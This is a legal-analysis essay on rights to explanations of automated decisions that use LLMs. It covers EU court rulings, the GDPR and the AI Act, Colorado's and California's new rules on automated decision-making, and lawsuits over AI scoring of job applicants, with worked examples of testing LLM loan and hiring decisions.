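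The ruling makes it much harder for an institution to avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve the machine's output. If an LLM grades loan files from 1 to 10 and officers almost always refuse anything below 4, the grade is probably the decision, even though an officer signs the letter. An LLM that writes a one-page summary is a harder case. The officer may rely on it completely, but SCHUFA concerned a probability about a person's future behaviour, and a summary need not contain any assessment. A court could still extend the reasoning to summaries, because one that omits facts in a borrower's favour can lead to a refusal as surely as a low grade. The GDPR protects only living people, so the bakery with the 80-page loan file has no claim if it is a company.

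National courts have applied the test beyond credit. Austria's public employment service had developed an algorithm that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, and a lower court had accepted it because counsellors made the final decision. Two weeks after SCHUFA, the country's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's ruling. The crucial question was now how far the counsellors actually relied on the algorithm.

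### A phone contract at €10 a month

The second case, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when an Austrian mobile operator refused to give or extend a contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month, and she asked why.

The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that she had very good credit, although the profile behind the refusal evidently showed the opposite. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had already done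 enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

She challenged that refusal too, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. The expert said CK should receive the data about her that went into each factor, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure. The Court of Justice answered five years and four months after CK had won.

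The Court of Justice started with the wording, which varies by language. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of "meaningful" emphasise the information's usefulness, the Romanian its relevance, and the Spanish and Polish its importance. The court treated these meanings as complementary. Turning to the purpose of the right, it reasoned that people can't effectively give their point of view or contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the rights in Article 22 would fall short of their purpose without an explanation. The court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result.

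The court included the result, which went further than Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had thought the text allowed. Their reading of the drafting history may well be correct, but the court, much like Selbst and Powles, gave more weight to the purpose of the information.

### What the explanation must contain

The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and the person must be able to tell from it which of their data the controller used. According to the Court of Justice, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. But the controller can't refuse to explain a decision because the process is complex. The CFPB took the same view of American lenders in a 2022 circular, but that was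 only guidance, whereas the Court's judgment binds courts throughout the EU.

The Vienna expert's list therefore asked for the wrong sort of document. A validator can use a formula to recompute scores, but most applicants couldn't. The four-line scorecard would easily meet the European requirement, because its formula is a sum and a half-page letter could set out the lines, the applicant's points and the cut-off. That letter would give her more information than an American notice has to, because it would show how each factor counted against her. But American applicants receive the reasons, or at least a notice of their right to them, without asking, while a European applicant has to know to ask, and the controller normally has a month to reply.

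The court also suggested that a shorter explanation could be enough for profiling like CK's. The controller would tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The court left it to the national court to decide whether this is sufficient in a given case.

The word "actually" is the most demanding part of the formula, because a clear explanation still breaches the duty if it misdescribes how the result was reached. The agency's statement about equal weighting was short and clear, but it could not explain why CK's records showed excellent credit while the phone company treated CK as having none. The Court of Justice held that if the two results did differ, the agency must explain the difference and say how it had arrived at the real one.

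It is less certain that CK can check whether an explanation is faithful. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to do so. The Court of Justice covered this question in its general answer, and said only that her right to check the accuracy of her personal data comes from another part of Article 15. She can find out that the agency has the wrong address for her, but if the address is right and the agency misdescribes how it affected her score, she probably needs a regulator or a judge to discover the error.

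### Trade secrets

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The person may receive only part of the information, but should not be refused all of it.

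This works well for a scoring formula, because a judge or an expert can read the formula in private, compare it with the explanation, and tell the applicant whether the two match. In Rudin's terms, private review deals with opacity that comes from secrecy.

It does much less about opacity that comes from complexity. If a bank in Vienna rents an LLM from an American developer, it can give the court its instructions to the model and the applicant's file, but not the weights, which it has never had. Data protection authorities can demand information from a company that processes data on a controller's behalf as well as from the controller, so an authority might obtain the weights from the developer. It still couldn't work out from billions of numbers why the model refused the applicant. The authority would learn more if an expert could run altered copies of her file through the same version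 of the model. That would be closer to what the Vienna expert wanted to do with a year's worth of other people's scores, which was to test the explanation against the system's behaviour.

### What a controller could truthfully say about an LLM

Suppose the 470-point applicant lives in Vienna, the bank's LLM refuses her without human involvement, and she asks for an explanation under Article 15. The bank can easily and honestly describe the procedure, which answers part of her request. It can tell her that an LLM read her credit report, bank statements and letter, give her the substance of the LLM's instructions, and say that nobody reviewed the result.

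The principles are harder to explain, because the judgment requires those the system actually applied. The bank can't just cite its instructions to the model, which may have been to consider income, debts and payment history. The model's own statement of its reasons may also leave out what changed the answer, as it often did in the experiments with altered loan files. Nor can the bank say with confidence which of her data the model used, and a forty-page list of everything in the file would tell her about as little as the complex formula would have.

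The bank can still follow the court's suggestion of varying the data. Suppose it runs the original file 50 times and the model refuses the loan 46 times. With credit utilisation lowered from 50% to 30%, the model refuses 4 times. The bank can then tell the applicant that she would very probably have got the loan if she had been using 30% of her available credit. This explanation is short, true and useful to her, and it doesn't depend on the model's own account of its decision.

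Suppose the bank also corrects the grammar in her letter, changing nothing else, and the model refuses 9 times out of 50. This also varies her personal data. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that a candidate's written answers in an exam were his personal data, and a letter to a bank is hard to distinguish from an exam script. A reply that mentioned only her utilisation would be accurate but would omit a principle the model had applied. The bank would have to look for such effects before it could honestly claim to have explained the decision. The judgment does not settle how many variations the bank must try, because the question does not arise for an ordinary scoring formula, which has a fixed set of inputs.

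Repeated runs could also show that the result was largely chance, which banks would be reluctant to put in writing. If the model refused her unaltered file 27 times out of 50, the truthful explanation is that her case was borderline.

The hospital bill mentioned in her letter raises a further problem. Article 22 forbids basing an automated decision on sensitive data, including data about health or religion, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Unlike a scorecard with no line for health, an LLM that reads the whole letter can use the bill, even if illness never appears in its stated reasons. The bank could remove such passages before the model processes the letter, but that would also remove her best explanation for the card balance.

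None of this makes LLM decisions unlawful in Europe. A bank could meet the duty by having the LLM fill in a scorecard, as in the design discussed earlier, or by testing each refusal it has to explain. Testing takes many runs of the model per request, but the bank only has to do it for people who ask for an explanation.

In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated decisions adequately to customers who asked for reasons. The company's algorithms had rejected their credit card applications even though they had good credit.

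### The Digital Omnibus

Nine months after the phone contract judgment, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Commission presented the package on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

The Commission's proposal would have replaced the opening of Article 22, a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with a statement of when controllers may make them. The three permitted grounds would have stayed the same. The Commission also wanted to specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a rejected loan applicant can argue that the automated decision wasn't necessary because the bank's loan officers could have made it. The change would have removed that argument.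 The right to an explanation would have remained, and it might have covered more decisions because controllers could have lawfully automated more of them.

On 20 February, the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate, circulated a first compromise draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the draft. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that it appears to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, along with a narrower definition of personal data.

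The governments agreed on a common position only on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and Germany had wanted the effects assessed first. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White describes the main changes to the GDPR, including those on AI training and biometric verification. She does not mention Article 22, which suggests that the governments have not revived the contested change to it. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text. Until they finish, the Commission's version remains under consideration and the current Article 22 remains the law.

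The package also includes a less conspicuous change to the right of access, which could matter more to someone who wants an explanation because the right that CK won is part of it. Article 12(5) already lets controllers refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, or charge a fee for them. The Commission proposed to extend this to people who use the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A refused applicant often wants the explanation in order to get the loan or to sue, and her lender could claim that neither has much to do with data protection.

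That would be hard to reconcile with earlier case law. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could obtain a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. The change would also weaken one of the more effective uses of the GDPR so far. In the Netherlands, Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud used access requests to find out why. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in their favour in April 2023, after finding that human involvement in some of these dismissals was little more than symbolic. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, mentions the drivers in connection with a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data protection rights.

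The governments moved towards a narrower test. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 22 June, would treat a request as excessive if the controller can demonstrate an "abusive intention". Its examples include offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit, and making a request in order to demand compensation afterwards. Neither should concern most refused applicants. Another example is more worrying because it covers requests made with the intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". A lender in a lawsuit might claim that this is the intention behind any request whose answer could help the other side.

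### The AI Act's right to an explanation

If a caseworker seriously considers an algorithm's output but doesn't rely on it strongly, the decision isn't solely automated, and Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR may not entitle the person affected to an explanation. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has a provision for such cases.

Article 86 gives a person the right to clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. The deployer must explain "the role of the AI system" in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision". The right applies when the deployer based its decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III to the Act, which covers credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits, life and health insurance, education, policing and migration, among other uses. The decision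 must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, including scores on which others draw strongly | Based on output from a high-risk system, even if a person decides |
| Who explains | The controller | The deployer |
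| What the person learns | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and the reasons for the result | What part the AI system played, and the main elements of the decision |
| When it is unavailable | The authority or court may limit it to protect secrets or other people's data | Critical infrastructure; where other laws restrict it; where EU law already provides the right |
| Applies from | May 2018 | August 2026 or December 2027, depending on the reading |

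A deployer using an LLM can give this explanation far more easily than the one the GDPR requires. For example, an employer might use an LLM to rank 120 applicants and have a recruiter read every application as well. The recruiter rejects the applicant ranked 34th because he lacks a licence the job requires. Without knowing why the model ranked him 34th, the employer can truthfully say that the system ranked him, that the recruiter saw the rank, and that the missing licence decided the matter.

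The explanation becomes much less informative if the recruiter opens only the top 20 applications. The rank is then the main element of the decision, and the text doesn't make clear whether the employer must also explain what produced it. On a narrow reading, the employer could reply that the applicant ranked too low for anyone to look at his application, which would disclose that a system was used but explain little else. However, nobody exercised any judgement about him, so SCHUFA would probably bring the decision under the GDPR, where he can demand the principles actually applied.

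Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is meant to cover decisions that the GDPR misses. It isn't clear how many of those there are. The recital on Article 86 refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, which sounds very like the decisions that draw strongly on a score, which the GDPR already covers. If the two phrases mean the same thing, Article 86 covers almost nothing that the GDPR doesn't. But the article itself doesn't contain "mainly" or a similar word, and a recital can't narrow a binding provision, so the broader reading of Article 86 is better.

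Other laws may further reduce the role of Article 86. A 2023 directive on consumer credit entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of their credit assessment, including its logic, whenever the assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if the processing isn't solely automated. National rules under that directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026, so someone applying for an ordinary consumer loan may have little need for Article 86.

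A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. A bank could argue that this exemption covers an LLM that summarises files. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they evaluate aspects of someone's life such as her finances or reliability. A tool that extracts figures from payslips would probably be exempt, but one whose summaries comment on how reliable the borrower seems would not.

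### Whether the right already applies

Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the rules on high-risk systems. A second omnibus, on AI, postponed those rules. The Council adopted it on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery on 2 August 2028.

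The postponement concerns Chapter III of the Act, which contains the duties of developers and deployers. Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. Lawmakers could have named Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it, and they evidently considered people's rights. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* notes that the deal set fixed dates for the right under Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when using a high-risk system to make decisions about them.

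The opposing reading relies on the words "high-risk AI system". Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, including which Annex III systems can use the exemption for preparatory tasks. Article 6 is in the first section of Chapter III, and the Commission's proposed postponement covered the first three sections. One can argue that until Article 6 applies, no Annex III system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 covers no systems. A defender of the literal reading can answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list exists whether or not the duties have begun.

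The second reading is more persuasive, because a list without Article 6 would include even the systems that lawmakers chose to leave out. The Act's transitional rule supports the same conclusion. It originally exempted operators of high-risk systems in use before 2 August 2026 until their design changes significantly, and the Commission proposed to move that date along with the others. Deployers of older systems could then refuse a request under Article 86 whichever reading is correct.

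A cautious employer might answer such requests now, since it takes little work to write a truthful account of what the system did and why the recruiter said no. But a rejected applicant who doesn't know that an LLM ranked him is unlikely to ask, and the employer's duty under Article 26(11) to tell him doesn't begin until December 2027.

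## Colorado and California rules on automated decisions

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado employer that uses an LLM to rank job applicants will have to tell the people it rejects what role the LLM played, even if they don't ask. New California regulations will apply to employers from the same day. Both states use the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for software that makes or shapes decisions about people, although California's definition is much narrower. In 2024, Colorado passed a stronger duty to explain such decisions, but repealed it before it took effect.

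### From reasons to disclosure of use

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, Governor Jared Polis signed it despite misgivings about its "complex compliance regime" and then formed a working group to propose revisions. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May 2026 Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services.

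The two laws give different rights to a person who receives a bad decision:

| | SB 24-205 (never in force) | SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the decision | The principal reason or reasons | Not required |
| The software's part in it | How far and in what way it contributed | The role it played, in plain language |
| The data used | Types and sources, in the notice | Types, categories and sources, on request |
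| The software's name, version and developer | Not required | On request |
| Deadline for the notice | None | 30 days after the decision |
| Wrong data | A chance to correct it | Instructions for correcting it |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The 2024 law required "principal reasons," which is also the standard in the federal rules on refusing credit. The new statute replaces this with disclosure of use, which means telling people that an automated system took part in a decision and what role it played, but not why the decision went against them. An employer could write, "We have decided not to offer you the job. An automated system scored your application, and a recruiter considered the score." This letter would probably satisfy the statute if it also explained how the applicant could request more information and use her other rights.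 The 2024 law would also have required a reason, such as too little experience.

Job applicants lose the most from the repeal because they have no general right to be given reasons. Colorado's privacy law requires a description of the logic behind some profiling, but it does not protect job applicants. The repeal matters less to people refused a loan, because federal law already entitles them to the lender's principal reasons. Colorado lets the lender use the federal notice to meet both federal and state requirements if it adds the state's information. The repeal also matters less to people who lose Medicaid or food assistance, because federal rules require those programmes to give reasons.

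One argument for the weaker clause is that a duty to give reasons might lead employers to copy whatever reasons the LLM gave, and a short, true letter is better than detailed reasons that are false. However, the 2024 clause would also have encouraged employers to choose tools whose reasons they could establish, and the new statute removes most of that incentive.

Some of it remains in the provision on human review. A reviewer must have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", but the statute doesn't require the company to explain those factors to the applicant. For an LLM, this provision may be harder to comply with than the notice requirement, because a vendor's manual can list the factors the model is supposed to use but not the ones that lowered a particular applicant's score.

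### What else the legislature dropped and kept

The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes, assess the impact of their systems and send certain notices to the attorney general. The new law drops all these requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine and Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Without an impact assessment that compares outcomes for many applicants, a rejected applicant who suspects bias has only her own letter as evidence, and the new law doesn't require that letter to give a reason.

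An applicant can still sue under anti-discrimination law. SB 26-189 requires courts to divide fault between the software's developer and the company that used it, and it voids contracts that would shift one side's liability for its own discrimination to the other. Applicants elsewhere are already suing over AI scores under older laws, as in *Mobley v. Workday* and *Kistler v. Eightfold*.

Companies must keep records of their compliance for at least three years. The statute gives version identifiers, change logs and documents about fixes as examples. It doesn't mention the prompt or the model's output, although a court would need both to test whether an explanation was faithful.

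### Which uses of an LLM count

The duties apply when software "materially influences" a decision. This means its output is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

The statute therefore covers an LLM that makes decisions or scores people, but not one that only drafts the refusal letter. An LLM that summarises files is also exempt unless it produces a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the decision. This exemption is broad, because an employer need not tell an applicant that an LLM summarised his application, even if the summary left out his professional licence. The applicant could argue that deciding what to leave out is itself an inference, but the statute does not settle this.

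The law exempts a spreadsheet that requires human analysis, unless it uses machine learning or an LLM. A recruiter's own points table could therefore fall outside the law until the employer has an LLM fill it in.

General-purpose chatbots are exempt if nobody intends or configures them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid it. If a recruiter pastes CVs into one to rank them, the law probably applies to her employer. But the chatbot's developer has to give the employer documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed the product for this purpose. The employer has to give the applicant details of the software and its data only as far as the developer supplied the necessary information, so the applicant would learn that a chatbot ranked him but perhaps little else.

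Several industries have exemptions. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most healthcare providers and health plans need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, but the full rules apply when they hire staff. Most of the law does not apply to fraud-prevention tools or federally regulated medical devices.

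Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so rejected applicants can't sue under this law over a missing or misleading notice. A company that breaks the rules usually gets 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. That grace period ends in 2030. The law covers small companies as well as large ones, but the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take four tenths of one full-time employee.

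### Principal reasons return in draft rules

SB 26-189 required the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The informal comment period closed on 13 July, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law released the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August.

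The August draft restored what the legislature had removed. The notice would have to describe the "principal reason(s)" for the outcome specifically and accurately, and a company that couldn't accurately explain them would be in breach. The CFPB had taken the same position on credit in its 2022 circular, which it later withdrew. If a score was among the reasons, the company would also have to disclose the score and the personal data used to produce it.

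The draft's examples show how little a reason could contain. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. In another example, a software developer who misses a promotion is told the reasons were her performance evaluation scores for the past six years and her score on a technical test. As with American credit notices, the company would name the factors but would not have to explain how they counted against her.

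*Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the draft as going well beyond the statute. The legislature wanted the rules to ensure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions", which supports Weiser's position because information without reasons is hard to call meaningful. But the 2024 law contained the words "principal reason or reasons", and the legislature removed them. It could have kept the phrase if it wanted companies to keep giving reasons, so a company that challenged a rule requiring them in court would have a serious argument.

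### When a recruiter has seen the score

Weiser's department circulated an interim draft on 6 October. The fullest response was *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. The Chamber mainly objected to the draft's presumption that software had materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker had reviewed the output, and the output was consistent with the outcome. A company could rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information.

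The Chamber argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter may agree with the software for reasons of her own. That is true, but the employer can test for it by hiding the scores from its recruiters for a random sample of applications and comparing their choices with the ones they make when they see the scores. If the choices hardly differ, the employer has good evidence against the presumption. An applicant cannot run that experiment, so it makes sense to put the burden on the employer.

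The Chamber also opposed giving people their final rank or score on request, since competitors or fraudsters might use it to work out how a model operates. This objection is stronger for simple scoring formulas than for LLMs, because a single rank reveals very little about an LLM. Weiser's department had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber pointed out that this statement was not binding and asked for at least twelve months after publication. Its complaint has some merit, because Weiser's term ends in January 2027 and his successor can set other priorities.

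Technology and banking groups also pressed for changes at the public hearing on 26 October, citing conflicts with existing laws and the short timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls for Longer Compliance Window*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the proposed rules a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of them would let companies continue to avoid responsibility.

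Weiser adopted final rules on 19 November and kept the presumption, according to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. Staney quotes a rule that counts a rank, score or recommendation as an influence if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". He writes that an employer can rebut this only with evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree.

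The final wording on principal reasons matters more to rejected applicants. If it follows the August draft, Colorado will have restored by regulation most of the explanation duty that its legislature repealed. Otherwise, the notice must only disclose that an automated system was used, as the statute requires.

### The xAI lawsuit and federal pressure

In April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok models, asked a federal court to block the 2024 law. Weiser agreed to hold off on enforcement, and the court made that agreement an order on 27 April. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, he may not open an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. xAI had until 11 June to file a new request. Mills (2026) reported on 8 October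 in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended.

The order permanently bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur while it is in force. If it is still in force in January and the court rules on 1 March, the attorney general could never act against an employer for failing to send notices in January. Nobody else can enforce the duty, so rejected applicants might have rights from 1 January but no way to make employers respect them.

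The federal government has also tried to stop state AI laws. Congress considered blocking them through a budget bill in 2025, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and criticising Colorado's by name. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

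The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a policy statement aimed at companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the commission warned that these companies risk deceiving consumers. Under the 2024 law, a company's duty of care to prevent discrimination might well lead it to change how its model scores people. The replacement drops that duty, which makes the law weaker but also less exposed to the commission's warning, because telling rejected applicants that a model scored them doesn't change the output.

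### California's narrower test and fuller explanation

California's regulations implement the state's consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses covered by that law. A business is exempt if it has annual revenue below about $28 million, handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law has no size limit and also applies to non-profits.

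The software must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which means the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Industry groups prefer this test. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) urged Colorado to narrow its own test, which covers any output that is more than a trivial factor.

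California's test also differs from the European one because it depends on what the reviewer does, while the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case considered how strongly a decision draws on a score. If a recruiter carefully reads every application and then always follows the LLM's ranking, she is probably involved enough to take the employer outside California's rules, but in Europe the ranking might still count as the decision.

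People whom California's regulations do cover can learn more than Colorado's statute guarantees. On request, a business must explain the tool's logic, meaning how it processed their information to generate the output, and must describe how the business used that output. Zweifel-Keegan includes the parameters and the output itself in the explanation of logic. The word "parameters" is awkward for an LLM, because in machine learning it usually means the model's weights, which would tell an applicant nothing. A useful answer is as hard to produce under California's rules as it was for the bank in Vienna.

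The business must also let people opt out of the software or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Hiring tools that only assess whether applicants can do the job are exempt from this requirement if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

### An applicant ranked 34th

Suppose an employer large enough to be covered by California's rules uses an LLM to rank 120 applicants, and its recruiter reads only the top ten applications. The employer rejects the applicant ranked 34th.

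Both states' rules apply to him. In Colorado, the ranking clearly affected the outcome, since it determined whose applications the recruiter read. In California, nobody analysed anything about him except his rank, so the LLM replaced the human decision. The employer would owe him the following:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| When he applies | Notice that it uses such software, and how to find out more | Notice of the data that affect the ranking, how it uses the ranking, the recruiter's role and his rights |
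| Within 30 days of the decision | The decision, the ranking's role in it and his rights | Nothing |
| If he asks | The software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data | How the LLM processed his information, his rank and how the employer used it |
| Reasons for his rank | Not under the statute; required under the August draft | As far as the tool's logic covers them |
| Human reconsideration | If commercially reasonable | An opt-out or an appeal, unless the hiring exception applies |

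In Colorado, an accurate rejection letter might read, "An automated system ranked all 120 applications. Our recruiter read the ten it ranked highest, and yours was not among them." Even without reasons, this is useful to the applicant, who learns that no person considered the application and may want to ask for a review. Writing only that software had "assisted our recruiter" would misrepresent the ranking's role.

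If the employer also had to give principal reasons, it could give the applicant his rank and list the documents behind it, but "your CV and cover letter" would tell him almost nothing. To find a better reason, it could add a professional licence to a copy of his CV and run the ranking 50 times. If he reached the top ten in 45 of those runs, compared with 2 without the licence, the employer could name the missing licence with some confidence. That reason would hold only for this group of applicants, because a ranking compares people with each other. Against weaker competition, he might have reached the top ten without the licence.

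Suppose he does have the licence and the LLM overlooked it. Under Colorado's rules, he receives instructions for correcting inaccurate personal data, but his CV was accurate, and the right to correction doesn't cover scores or predictions. He could have corrected a form entry such as "licence: none" if the LLM had filled one in, but an LLM that ranks him directly from his CV may leave no such entry.

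His better remedy in Colorado is human review. The reviewer would have to read his application and couldn't simply defer to the rank, so she would probably notice the licence. But if all 110 applicants whom the recruiter never read asked for a review, the employer would have to do most of the reading that it had bought the LLM to avoid, and it might argue that reviewing them all isn't commercially reasonable. Under the August draft, it would have had to prove that with specific evidence. The draft also allowed 45 days for a review, by which time somebody else might have the job, although it required the employer to suspend the decision where possible.

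The recruiter also rejected the applicant ranked 7th, but read her application first. In Colorado, the employer must presumably send her the same kind of notice, because the recruiter had seen her rank, unless the employer can show that the rank made no real difference. In California, the regulations give her no right to learn how the LLM ranked her if the recruiter understood the ranking, weighed it against the rest of her application and was free to ignore it.

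## Lawsuits over AI scoring of job applicants

In most of the United States, an employer can legally reject an applicant for almost any nondiscriminatory reason without explaining the decision or disclosing that software ranked the applicant. Rejected applicants have therefore turned to older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, two applicants are suing under the law on credit reports, and in *Mobley v. Workday*, others are suing under the laws against discrimination.

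It is hard to say how many applicants this affects. In a 2025 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, 43% of organisations used AI for personnel work. About half of those used it in recruiting, and 44% of the recruiting users used it to screen résumés, or roughly one in ten of all organisations surveyed. Large employers use such software far more. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) cites 2023 press figures showing that nearly two thirds of companies with more than 5,000 employees used AI to screen out candidates. Neither source separates LLMs from older software, and current figures are probably higher.

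### The match score in *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in a California court on 20 January 2026. Both women have managed technology projects for over ten years. Kistler applied to PayPal and Bhaumik to Microsoft, and neither got an interview. Both employers used Eightfold's software. Bhaumik received an automated rejection for one job, on responsible AI, two days after she applied.

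According to the complaint, Eightfold gives each applicant a match score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and employers typically read only the applications with high scores. One of Eightfold's engineers described the method in a post. First, an LLM compares the job description with the applicant's profile. It can recognise, for example, that a machine learning engineer at a fintech company and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work. The software then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the fit in seniority, the applicant's resemblance to people who have done the job well, and how likely the applicant is to join a company like the employer's. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, combines these features into a prediction.

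The plaintiffs allege that, besides the résumé, the data include information from professional sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, the employer's records, and Eightfold's own inferences about an applicant's personality and future career. They also allege "upon information and belief" that Eightfold collected their location data and internet activity. Lawyers use that phrase for claims they suspect are true but can't yet prove. Eightfold denies scraping social media, according to Fisher Phillips (2026).

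If the engineer's description is right, the LLM doesn't set the score alone. The system resembles the design in which an LLM fills in a form and a simpler model decides. The engineer calls some of the features interpretable and the last step explainable, so Eightfold may well be able to tell which features lowered a particular score. But the law the plaintiffs rely on probably wouldn't require the company to disclose them.

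### What the credit reporting law would give applicants

The plaintiffs argue that the score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the 1970 law that also governs notices to borrowers about their credit reports. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out that they don't argue the score is biased. The law's broad definition of a consumer report covers any communication by a consumer reporting agency about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, if the purpose is to help decide whether to employ her. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information, for a fee, to supply reports to others.

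If Eightfold fits that definition, applicants have the same rights as people who undergo a background check:

| Stage | What the applicant receives | What he learns about his score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the employer obtains the report | A separate notice and a request for permission | That there will be a report |
| Before a rejection based on the report | A copy of it and a summary of his rights | The score and whatever else the report contains |
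| After the rejection | A notice naming the agency | That the report played a part |
| If he asks the agency | The information in his file and its sources | The data, perhaps without the score |
| If he disputes an entry | An investigation and, if he is right, a correction | Whether that entry was wrong |

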